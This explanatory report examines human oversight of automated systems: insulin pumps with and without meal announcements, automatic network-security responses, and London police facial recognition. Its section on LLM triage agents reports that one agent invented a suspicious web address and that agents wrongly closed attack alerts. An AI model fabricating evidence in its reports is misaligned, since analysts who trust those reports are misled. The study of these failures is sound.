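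Commercial systems differ in how far they look ahead. Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026), in *The CRUMB study*, contrast two of them. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose up to half an hour ahead. MiniMed's 780G reacts to the readings so far, using a formula of this kind:

insulin rate = a × (gap between glucose and target) + b × (sum of past gaps) + c × (speed of change).

The numbers a, b and c determine how strongly the pump responds to each part. Engineers have long used the same method to control the temperature of ovens and the speed of motors.

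### What the software learns

Much of this is ordinary control engineering. People wrote the formulas, and the software fills in a few numbers for each wearer. Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's software, starts from the wearer's weight and total daily insulin (Innolitics, 2025). Other systems keep adjusting such numbers. The CamAPS HX app, for example, automatically calculates how strongly insulin affects the wearer and how long it stays active, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents with type 1*.

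Machine learning plays a larger part in AIDANET, a system from the University of Virginia. It uses a neural network, a model that learns from examples, which mainly learned to copy an earlier dosing algorithm that engineers already understood. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of the network's small boluses were within about 0.03 units of the original's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 3.9 mmol/L. The network needs about a three-hundredth of the memory, so it fits more easily on a small device. A newer component, which gives early insulin for a meal, does more than copy. In a trial listed by Syfrah, it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

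Lal and colleagues point out that the first people to live with automated dosing and no meal announcements used systems without machine learning. Their experience and the OpenAPS trial below therefore show what happens when people do less, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

### What the wearer still does

Most automated pumps on sale are hybrid closed-loop systems, which adjust the insulin between meals but need help with the meals themselves. The teacher still has several jobs:

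- Before she eats, she estimates the carbohydrate in the meal and enters it. The pump calculates a bolus, and she confirms it.
- Before she exercises, she switches to a setting with a higher glucose target, because exercise can make insulin act more strongly.
- She replaces the sensor and the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin.
- If the sensor fails, she may have to take over the dosing herself.

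She therefore approves the meal bolus and controls most of the rest through the pump's settings. She can also suspend the pump.

Infusion sets are a particular weakness because the algorithm can't detect whether the insulin has reached the body. If the tube is blocked, the user's glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but the extra insulin doesn't arrive either. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #4 Highlights* (2026) reports a survey of 248 people in which 49% of pump users had experienced high glucose with no obvious cause. Among those who then changed their infusion set or pump, 71% had reached at least 16.7 mmol/L. Only 3% of cases had set off a blockage alarm. Sequel, whose pump is meant to detect blockages sooner, hosted the session and so had a reason to present the problem as common. But the American College of Physicians (2025) describes a similar pattern in a trial of automated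 delivery, where most of the extra non-serious adverse events were high glucose from infusion-set problems.

### Why unannounced meals are difficult

A healthy pancreas releases insulin almost directly into the liver's blood supply as soon as food arrives. A pump delivers it under the skin, where it takes time to start working and then keeps working for hours. If the teacher announces a meal to the pump and takes her bolus beforehand, the insulin starts working as the carbohydrate reaches her blood. If she doesn't, the algorithm can only respond after her glucose has begun to rise.

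The pump can't simply catch up after a meal with a large dose. Insulin typically takes three to four hours to clear, according to a talk by the endocrinologist Gregory Forlenza reported by Close Concerns, and this limits how aggressively a pump can act. A dose big enough to flatten a peak at one o'clock may still be lowering the user's glucose at four, after the meal has been absorbed. The algorithm also has to distinguish a meal from a faulty reading, and every extra reading it waits for delays the insulin.

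Lo Presti and colleagues measured how announcing a meal to the pump affected 20 adolescents in Sicily who used either the MiniMed or the Tandem. Each ate the same small breakfasts, with about 30 grams of carbohydrate, some announced and some not.

| | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in glucose after two hours | 1.7 mmol/L | 4.0 mmol/L |
| Average peak | 10.1 mmol/L | 12.5 mmol/L |
| Rise in glucose after four hours | 0.1 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
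| Time below 3.9 in the four hours after eating | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The pumps brought glucose back to its starting level within four hours whether or not the meal was announced, but the peak was higher after unannounced meals. Announcing a meal also carries a risk, as the last row shows, because a person who overestimates the meal or doesn't finish it has already taken the insulin. After unannounced meals, glucose rose less with MiniMed's reactive formula than with Tandem's predictive one (3.1 against 4.8 mmol/L after two hours). The adolescents used their own pumps, with different sensors, so this is weak evidence that one method is better. A plate of pasta could easily contain three times as much carbohydrate as these breakfasts and would be a harder test.

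### CLOSE IT: the same pump with and without announcements

The clearest evidence on what meal announcements contribute comes from CLOSE IT, a trial in Australia and New Zealand reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026). Adults with type 1 diabetes used an Android phone running the OpenAPS algorithm, connected to a commercial sensor and pump. For the first 12 weeks, everyone counted carbohydrates and took meal boluses, while the researchers reviewed each person's data weekly and helped them adjust their settings. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 people to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue, and followed both groups for another 12 weeks.

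They compared time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, over the last 14 days of each phase.

| | Stopped announcing | Kept announcing |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range at the end of the run-in | 69% | 70% |
| Time in range at the end of the trial | 66% | 69% |

After adjustment for the run-in, those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 points less to 1.7 points more, so the true average effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of an hour and a half a day to a gain of 25 minutes.

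The trial was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is no worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 7 points, which the registry entry, ANZCTR's *Randomised controlled trial investigating the safety and efficacy of an open source* (2022), lists as the largest clinically acceptable difference. The interval stopped at 6.2, so the system passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 5 points.

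A 7-point drop in time in range is about 100 minutes a day. Someone at 70%, the level most people with diabetes should aim for, would fall to 63%. The margin also affected the size of the trial, because a smaller margin requires more participants. Assuming that time in range varied by 10 points between people, the researchers calculated that they needed 35 people in each group. They also planned to count how many people lost more than 5 points, which is useful because a small average loss can hide much larger losses in a few people.

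Under the trial's registry entry, participants who stopped announcing meals could still take a manual bolus if their glucose had been above 15.0 mmol/L for more than an hour, or if high glucose made them feel unwell. Otherwise they had to leave the dosing to the algorithm, even if their glucose stayed at 14 all afternoon. Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute (2025), which ran the trial, overlooked this rule when it said in its press release that all the dosing in this group was automatic.

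Lal and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CLOSE IT, report no significant difference in carbohydrate intake between the groups, so there is no clear evidence that people helped the algorithm in another way by eating less carbohydrate. The conference abstract *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)* reports no significant difference in time below range either. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months, was 6.9% in those who stopped and 6.8% in those who continued.

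The trial's conditions were fairly favourable. Participants had well-adjusted settings before they stopped announcing, and staff were available around the clock. The trial excluded anyone with recent severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, or anyone on a very low-carbohydrate diet. A new user with untested settings might lose more.

*Psychosocial impacts of cessation of meal announcement in a randomised controlled trial* reports that people who stopped announcing meals rated the system's usability at 85 out of 100, compared with 75 among those who kept announcing them. In interviews with ten of those who stopped, users described less mental effort and more freedom about when and what to eat, but also higher glucose after meals and a sense that they had gained weight. General health scores did not differ between the groups.

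Faster insulin may recover some of the loss. *Insulin aspart compared with faster aspart in fully closed loop insulin pump* reports that twenty of the people who had stopped announcing meals switched to a faster type for four weeks, and their time in the target glucose range rose from 65% to 68%. The interval for the difference just included zero. Nobody stayed on the old insulin as a comparison, so practice with the system could also explain the change.

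### Trials with other comparison groups

CLOSE IT changed only the announcements and kept the pump, sensor and algorithm the same. Other trials changed more than that and addressed different questions.

*Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)*, a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, tested AIDANET in people aged 14 to 60. Participants spent five days under supervision in a hotel and a week at home with remote monitoring. Researchers compared these periods with two weeks of the participants' usual treatment. Each participant had to live with someone who knew what to do about severe hypoglycaemia.

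In *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues report that 34 people finished the study. Their average glucose fell from 9.9 to 9.1 mmol/L, while their meal boluses fell from four a day to none. According to Type 1 Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, time in range rose by 6 percentage points overall and by about 13 in those who began with an HbA1c above 8%.

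Most of the improvement came at night, when hardly anyone eats, so AIDANET probably gained more from better control between meals than from handling meals without users announcing them. The comparison is also less clear than the abstract's title suggests. Forlenza and colleagues describe the usual treatment as hybrid closed-loop, but according to the registry entry, the trial also admitted people whose pumps had no automation, and Type 1 Better describes the usual care as a mixture of the two. Anyone who switched from a manual pump gained all the benefits of automation at once.

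Exercise remained a problem. In 82 supervised sessions, participants had to stop and take sugar for low glucose 16 times, or about once every five sessions. Their glucose never fell below 3 mmol/L, but in these cases a person had to make a correction that the pump could not.

CamDiab, the company behind CamAPS, compared its system with no automation in a trial of 26 adults with type 1 diabetes who used pumps and had an HbA1c of at least 8%. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults with Type 1* reports that each participant spent eight weeks using the CamAPS HX app without announcing meals and eight weeks using their usual pump with a glucose sensor, in random order. Time in range was better with the app, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

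That is good evidence that such people would be better off with the app than with a manual pump, but it does not show whether they would do better still with a hybrid system. Suppose a group would spend 45% of the time in range with a manual pump, 58% with full automation and 65% with a hybrid system. A trial like CamDiab's would show a gain of 13 percentage points from full automation, and one like CLOSE IT would show a loss of 7, although the automated system performed identically in both.

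| Trial | Compared with | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT | The same system with meal announcements | What the announcements add |
| FCL@Home | Each person's usual pump, hybrid or manual | Whether people do better than they did before |
| CamDiab's crossover | A pump and sensor without automation | What automation as a whole adds |

*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery in People With Type 2*, a meta-analysis, found that fully closed-loop systems raised time in range by 23 percentage points and hybrid systems, which require users to announce meals, by 13. This difference does not establish that people do better without announcing meals, because each kind of system had its own control groups, and the fully closed-loop trials may have enrolled people with more room to improve. The planned COYOTE trial, described in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully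 closed-loop insulin delivery*, will be much larger, with 244 people with type 2 diabetes, but it too compares full automation with standard insulin therapy, not with hybrid systems.

CamDiab's choice can still reasonably be defended, because a hybrid system works as intended only if people announce their meals, and many don't. Close Concerns reports on young people with hybrid pumps who gave themselves only about two boluses a day. They spent 55% of the time in range on one system and 47% on another, far below the 69% for the group in CLOSE IT that announced meals. That group had volunteered for a trial and learned to count carbohydrates, and researchers were watching their data. For a teenager who skips most boluses, the realistic alternative to full automation is a hybrid system used without most of the meal announcements it needs.

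The University of Virginia's AIDANET At Home study should help separate these effects. Its 40 participants use the same algorithm for four weeks with announcements and four weeks without, according to BiotechHunter's *AIDANET At Home Study*.

### Systems on their way to market

CamDiab received European approval (a CE mark) in January 2026 for CamAPS Liberty, an optional mode within the CamAPS FX app. The mode lets people with type 1 diabetes aged 13 or over stop counting carbohydrates and taking meal boluses for as long as they choose. Close Concerns described it as the first available system that does not need users to announce meals, but MedTech Dive reported in June that CamDiab had not yet launched it and expected to near the end of the year.

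Three US companies were still at the trial stage in June 2026:

| Company | System | Intended users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed | Vivera | Type 1 and type 2 | Main trial recruiting since February |
| Insulet | Not yet named | Type 2, on insulin | Main trial began in May; launch planned for 2028 |
| Tandem | Tandem Freedom | Not announced | Main trial planned for later in 2026 |

MedTech Dive reported in March that Insulet and Tandem both plan to apply to the FDA in 2027. Insulet will use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

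Early results look promising but come from small studies. In a feasibility study of Vivera, people had their glucose in the target range 73.8% of the time without manual input. Insulet's 24 participants reached 68% with the final version of its algorithm, but they had type 2 diabetes. Many people with type 2 still make some insulin, which makes their glucose easier to control, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would work for type 1.

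### Whether "fully closed loop" is the right name

All of these companies call their systems "fully closed loop". Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist who has used OpenAPS without announcing meals for years, told MedTech Dive that the term is a misnomer. When Lal goes for a run, he still has to tell the system that he needs less insulin. If the sensor fails, many pumps switch to a backup mode that needs the user's input.

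Lal and colleagues describe three meanings of "fully closed loop". Some researchers use it for any system that needs no meal announcements or manual boluses, some for one that needs no input at all, and some for one that nobody operates or oversees. They suggest describing systems by what the user still has to do. The step after hybrid systems is automated delivery without meal announcements, where the user still handles exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and equipment failures. The next step would be a system that needs no announcements, where the user handles only equipment failures. They reserve "fully closed loop" for a system that people can set and forget for several days.

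Insulet's chief executive defined a fully closed-loop system as one that adapts without any user intervention and does not need clinicians to choose the initial settings. OpenAPS would not meet that definition even if it handled exercise perfectly, because someone has to adjust its many settings first.

The entry rules of trials show how much these systems still rely on people. The Dutch trial *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* tested a pump that delivers both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. It excluded anyone who was unwilling to respond to alarms or who would be alone at night. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a person was supervising a system called "fully closed-loop" in the title.

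Lal's objection seems right for the whole task of keeping someone's glucose at a safe level, although the systems do dose meals on their own. The dispute matters because someone who buys a "fully" automated pump may not expect to have to tell it about a run.

### Letting people choose

CamDiab and MiniMed have made meal announcements optional. Candice Ward of CamDiab told MedTech Dive that the people in its trial had struggled with boluses, and that the company did not want to force the same approach on those who manage them well. In MiniMed's 24-person study, participants announced their meals for 30 days and then stopped for 30. When they could choose afterwards, they skipped announcements more often.

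OpenAPS users can already choose how much to tell the system at each meal. The teacher might count carbohydrates carefully before a pizza, enter a rough guess at a friend's house and announce nothing when she snacks at her desk. This lets her save her effort for the large meals, where the algorithm performs worst. The choice also suits people who dislike giving up control. Some FCL@Home participants reported losing control and flexibility, even though their glucose had improved on average.

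Giving users more choice makes the system harder to design, however. An algorithm that expects no meal announcements has to respond strongly to a sudden rise in glucose, but that response could be dangerous if the user has just taken a bolus for the same meal. More choice can also make the system harder to set up. Lal and colleagues note that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system and that few specialists know how to adjust them well.

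People may also get out of practice. Lal and colleagues observe that users who no longer announce meals can have trouble remembering to announce exercise, because they interact with the system so rarely. The same could happen with carbohydrate counting. If the teacher hasn't counted for six months and her sensor fails at dinner, she has to calculate a bolus by hand. Mihail Zilbermint, an endocrinologist at Johns Hopkins, told MedTech Dive that patients will need more education and a backup plan for such failures.

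A good average time in range does not show how much of this work users still do. If an aggressive algorithm often gives slightly too much insulin, an attentive user will eat a biscuit each time and the sensor will record normal glucose levels. Lal therefore wants trials to record what people do to avoid low glucose, so that researchers don't credit the algorithm with the users' work.

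## Software that detects and stops intrusions into computer networks

Security software monitors an organisation's computers and user accounts for signs of an intruder, and can cut off a machine or an account within minutes. Like an insulin pump, it often acts before a person has reviewed the decision, and people correct its mistakes afterwards. It may, for example, mistakenly cut off a nurse who is looking up a blood result.

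### From a suspicious event to a disabled account

Suppose a clerk opens a phishing attachment that the email filter missed. The attachment starts a program on the clerk's laptop that contacts an unfamiliar server. If the security software doesn't recognise the file, a machine-learning model can estimate how likely it is to be malicious. Cortex XDR, made by the US company Palo Alto Networks, can run such a model on the laptop itself.

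A single unusual event is weak evidence of an intrusion, since IT staff run unusual programs too. An unusual program on a clerk's laptop would look much more suspicious if the clerk's account then began logging in to dozens of other machines. Microsoft says its Defender product combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident before it takes drastic action. Defender does this with several kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

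The software can respond in five ways, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Log. Both products record events by themselves, which interrupts nobody.
2. Alert. Both also send alerts to the security team by themselves. If the software only sends an alert, the program keeps running until somebody reads it.
3. Quarantine a file. Defender removes malicious files without asking under full automation, the default for new customers since August 2020, according to documentation quoted in CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022). Cortex XDR stops malicious programs from running but by default leaves the file where it is, as Palo Alto Networks' *Set up malware prevention profiles* explains. A third product, described in Trellix's *Configuring malware protection*, neither detects nor quarantines malware until the customer switches this on.
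4. Isolate a machine. The machine loses all network access except its link to the security service. Defender can now do this to office workstations without approval, although the feature is still in preview. Cortex XDR does it when staff give the order or when an alert matches a rule that the customer has written.
5. Disable an account. Defender suspends an account by itself if it concludes with high confidence that an attacker is using it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an AI agent, now on sale, that also contains compromised accounts without waiting for a person.

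Defender's customers can instead choose a "semi" level of automation, at which some or all file removals need approval. But Microsoft notes that automatic attack disruption, which contains machines and accounts during an attack, needs no approval even at this level. The software might therefore need approval to remove a file from the clerk's laptop but not to cut the laptop off from other machines. A customer who wants to prevent this has to exclude the machine, which Microsoft discourages.

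People control these actions mainly by correcting them afterward. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* shows that staff can release a machine or an account from the incident's page. Mistakes are also easier to notice than in email filtering, because a clerk whose laptop goes offline will probably call the IT department.

Defender's automatic isolation also ends by itself after a set time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. If nobody intervenes, the device reconnects whether or not it is infected, so the security team has to finish its investigation before then.

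### Why speed favours automatic action

An intruder who controls one laptop usually tries to reach other machines next. If ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, spreads this way, it can shut down an organisation. Tom's Hardware Italia's *10.000 alert al giorno* reports that the US security company CrowdStrike has recorded intruders moving on from their first machine in as little as 51 seconds. It also reports that analysing one alert carefully takes 20 to 40 minutes, and that the average security team receives 10,000 alerts a day. At 30 minutes each, analysing one day's alerts would take 625 eight-hour shifts.

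Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The software spent 102 of those seconds linking the alerts and choosing a response, and 26 carrying it out. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and the 128 seconds leave out the time before that alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, a user opened the malicious file some time between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first serious alert came at 09:23. A response time of 128 seconds would also have been too slow for the fastest intruder that CrowdStrike recorded.

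In a slower attack described by Microsoft (2026), Defender raised alerts on the first day, while the intruder was still exploring the network. It acted against five compromised accounts on the second day, after the intruder had obtained passwords for several powerful accounts. An analyst who followed up the first day's alerts promptly could have intervened before then.

### Waiting for an analyst or acting at once

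The choice between waiting and acting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the software suspects that an intruder controls a machine. The example below makes these assumptions:

- An analyst takes 30 minutes to investigate and always reaches the right answer.
- A real attack has a 20% chance of spreading during those 30 minutes, which would cost $500,000.
- Isolating the machine at once stops a real attack completely.
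- If the alert is false, the analyst reconnects the machine after 30 minutes.
- A machine under real attack has to go offline sooner or later, so the cost of losing it is the same either way.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, and C the cost of isolating a harmless machine. The expected costs are:

- wait: p × 20% × $500,000 = p × $100,000
- act at once: (1 − p) × C

Acting at once is cheaper when p is greater than C ÷ (C + $100,000), which has the same form as the cut-off for declining a card payment. The table applies this formula to three machines, and the costs of a wrong isolation are also assumed.

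| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation | Act at once if p is above | Expected cost of waiting at p = 50% | Expected cost of acting at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop | $50 | 0.05% | $50,000 | $25 |
| Booking server | $10,000 | 9% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Computer that runs a production line | $300,000 | 75% | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Slight suspicion is enough to justify isolating the laptop, but the factory should want strong evidence before it stops the line. Microsoft says it keeps the confidence level for Defender's containment actions at 99% or higher. If that figure held for the production line, acting at once would cost $3,000 on average and waiting would cost $99,000. But it is an overall figure, and a factory may run old or specialised software that looks suspicious more often. It also doesn't show how many attacks Defender misses.

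Faster investigation does most to justify human approval where even a brief interruption is expensive. Elastic, which sells security software, says AI agents have cut its own investigations from 30 minutes to under three. If the chance of the attack spreading falls in proportion, to 2%, waiting costs p × $10,000. A wrong isolation of the laptop would also last a tenth as long and cost $5, so the laptop's cut-off would stay at 0.05%. If most of the $300,000 comes from restarting the production line, however, even a three-minute stoppage would cost nearly as much, and the production line's cut-off would rise to about 97%.

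Analysts also make mistakes. One who takes an attack for a false alarm would leave a connected machine on the network or reconnect an isolated one, so such mistakes increase the harm from both choices.

In a hospital, C is difficult to express in money because isolating a computer on a ward could hide test results and sepsis alerts from the staff who need them. The hospital could exclude that computer from automatic isolation, but a real attack on it would then have longer to spread. A researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that attackers could turn automatic responses against an organisation's own accounts, so the responses need testing for this reason too.

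### When many machines stop at once

The calculation treats each machine separately, but one badly written rule could isolate hundreds of them. Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings* describes a limit on how many machines the rules can isolate within a given number of hours. It works much like the limits that Monzo's engineers place on fraud controls. But a real attack on hundreds of machines would also reach the limit, and people would have to isolate the rest.

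In the best-known case of security software stopping many machines at once, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but it caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crash came from a mismatch in the number of inputs, which CrowdStrike's validation failed to catch (The Hacker News, 2024), and not from a model wrongly judging the computers to be under attack. The company had relied on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

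According to CrowdStrike, customers could choose to run the newest version of the main program or stay one or two versions behind. That choice did not apply to Rapid Response Content, the separate stream of detection data that included the faulty file, so a hospital that had stayed two versions behind could still receive the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so a hospital able to delay such updates by two hours would have avoided the crash. But delaying them also carries a risk, because they help the software recognise new attacks. A sensible compromise would be to update a few office computers first and the computers on the wards some hours later.

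TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that CrowdStrike changed its platform so that customers can decide where and when to install Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) also lists new automated tests, extra stages of deployment and acceptance checks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

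### AI agents that investigate alerts

Most alerts never lead to isolation. An analyst first decides which to investigate and which to close, a step called triage. Security analysts, like those in a bank's anti-money-laundering team, spend much of this time gathering records from different systems. AI agents built on language models can now do that for them.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built for the security team at a large US university. The agent looks up the suspicious address, finds the computer and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Two researchers joined the team as analysts for 14 months and built the agent around the team's procedures. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 real cases between late April and the end of July 2026.

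The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. Tom's Hardware Italia reports much higher agreement with human experts, more than 98%, for unnamed systems, but that figure looks like vendors' marketing.

In 34 of the 36 disagreements, the analysts judged the case less serious than the agent had. For instance, they closed as harmless 26 of the 40 cases the agent had marked as uncertain. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of web tunnel, which looks odd in a log. The analysts knew that such tunnels are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, but the agent lacked that information.

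The agent also made plainer mistakes. Once, an alert cited an example of malware as background, and the agent treated the malware as if it were on the user's computer. In another case it invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from.

The analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but any attack the agent missed would probably be among them. Nobody investigated those cases again without seeing the agent's report. Automation bias is a real possibility, since the analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases, and one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues are more reassured than this evidence warrants, though they point out that their analysts were not independent judges of accuracy.

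The time savings are also uncertain. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long cases took before they had the agent. One analyst estimated eight minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and that analyst's typical case took 20.6 minutes with the agent.

### What agents miss when the answers are known

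A test with known answers can show how many attacks an AI agent overlooks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, to five common designs of agent. The agents had to search the records and decide whether to close each alert or send it to an analyst.

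All five designs missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, did best overall. They all used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models would probably do better.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they may have searched in the wrong place. In 211 of the 602 investigations in which an agent wrongly closed an attack alert, it had found no records. Asking agents to check their own work led to more wrong decisions. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

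Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than the earlier designs required. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, nearly all of which were real attacks. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

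This is a large improvement with the same underlying model, but the test was narrow, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The system missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but gaining higher privileges is a more serious stage of the attack than scanning. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

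Attacks were also unusually common in the main test, at 18% of alerts. The system wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, if only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, about 8% of its escalations would be correct. The system would still help analysts greatly, because they would read about 13 alerts instead of 1,000.

Amazon Web Services reports similar results for its own agent on its own test. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent detected 97.1% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. It puts human analysts at 85% to 90% for detection and 70% to 80% for dismissing false alarms, but those ranges come from operational data, not from analysts working through the same 794 cases. The figures therefore can't show that the agent is better than an analyst.

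### What still waits for a person

The university's agent can read records but can't change anything. It can't disable an account or close a case, so analysts make the final decision on every case. Tsegai and colleagues likewise present their system as support for analysts, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

Defender can isolate a computer without human approval, while a person handles the less drastic step of closing an alert. If the software isolates a computer by mistake, its user will complain within minutes, but a wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder in the network with nobody looking. Isolation is also urgent, whereas closing an alert rarely is.

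Elastic uses fixed queries to close obvious false alarms without an analyst. Its AI agents investigate the remaining alerts and write a verdict before an analyst opens the case. This saves time but increases the risk of automation bias.

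## Live facial recognition by London's police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, has used it since 2016, at first in trials. Unlike security software that can disconnect a laptop from a network by itself, the system only alerts officers to a possible match, and they decide whether to approach the person.

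### From the watchlist to the approach

Police officers make several decisions before a Met camera van scans passers-by for wanted people, such as a man who failed to turn up in court. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the force's policy, describes these decisions. An officer applies in writing to use the cameras at a particular place, and an authorising officer agrees that this is proportionate. The policy allows the cameras in crime or missing-person hotspots, at events and sites that need protection, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear.

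The police also choose the watchlist, the set of photographs to search for. In a crime hotspot, it can include people suspected of the kinds of crime common there or of serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist held 15,537 people.

The software then works alone, turning each passing face into a set of numbers, comparing it with everyone on the watchlist and calculating a similarity score. If the score is above the threshold the Met has set, the system raises an alert.

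If a passer-by isn't similar enough to anyone on the watchlist, the system immediately deletes their biometric data and blurs their face on the operator's screen. This protects privacy, but it also prevents officers from noticing a match the software missed. The force keeps the ordinary video for up to 31 days and deletes the watchlist within 24 hours.

When someone's face sets off an alert, trained officers compare the camera image with the watchlist image and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, a search or detention. But the "general expectation" is that officers will speak to the person. The commander on the ground can end the deployment at any time.

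The police therefore have approval control over each approach and settings control over the scanning. If the officers do nothing, the man walks on, so they have to decide quickly.

### One set of errors, two rates

The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives these totals:

| | |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 |
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
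| Arrests | 962 |

The Metropolitan Police's press release on the report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is ten errors divided by all the faces scanned. This rate is the chance that the system will mistake a passer-by for somebody else, about 1 in 315,000 each time they pass a camera.

An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, or 0.48%, which gives a positive predictive value of 99.5%, far higher than for the sepsis alerts or the phishing filter. The 0.0003% rate is also correct, but an officer who took it as the chance that an alert was wrong would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 1,500.

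A correct alert means only that the system found someone on the watchlist. Even if every arrest followed an alert, more than half of the alerts led to no arrest. Some people are on the list so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The number of arrests depends on how the force counts them. Its lawyers told the High Court that 801 arrests in 2025 were "specifically as a result of LFR", according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*, but other police figures for that year are above 1,100.

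Officers can't always confirm who somebody is. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 2,400 alerts from January to early September 2026. It records 13 as confirmed false and nearly 40 as true but unconfirmed. If all the unconfirmed alerts were wrong, the share of false alerts would be about 2%, which is still low but four times the official 0.5%.

### What a stricter threshold may have missed

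The Met used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, then 0.62 for two weeks in July, and then 0.64. Holgate and Farbey report that from January to 10 September 2024 there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. The rates were far lower the following year, probably partly because the threshold was higher.

Correct alerts also became rarer. The figures imply about one for every 720 faces in 2024 and one for every 1,520 in the following year. Some of the difference may be wanted people whom the system would have flagged at the 0.6 threshold. But the Met also adopted a new policy on watchlists and locations in September 2024, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

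The police figures don't show what share of the wanted people who walk past the cameras the system detects, because nobody records those who pass without an alert. The Met could measure this by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras in a crowd.

### What officers did after the false alerts

Officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged. They may have caught these errors by comparing the images, although the force does not give their reason. They discovered the other six errors only by talking to the people flagged, which took less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the six.

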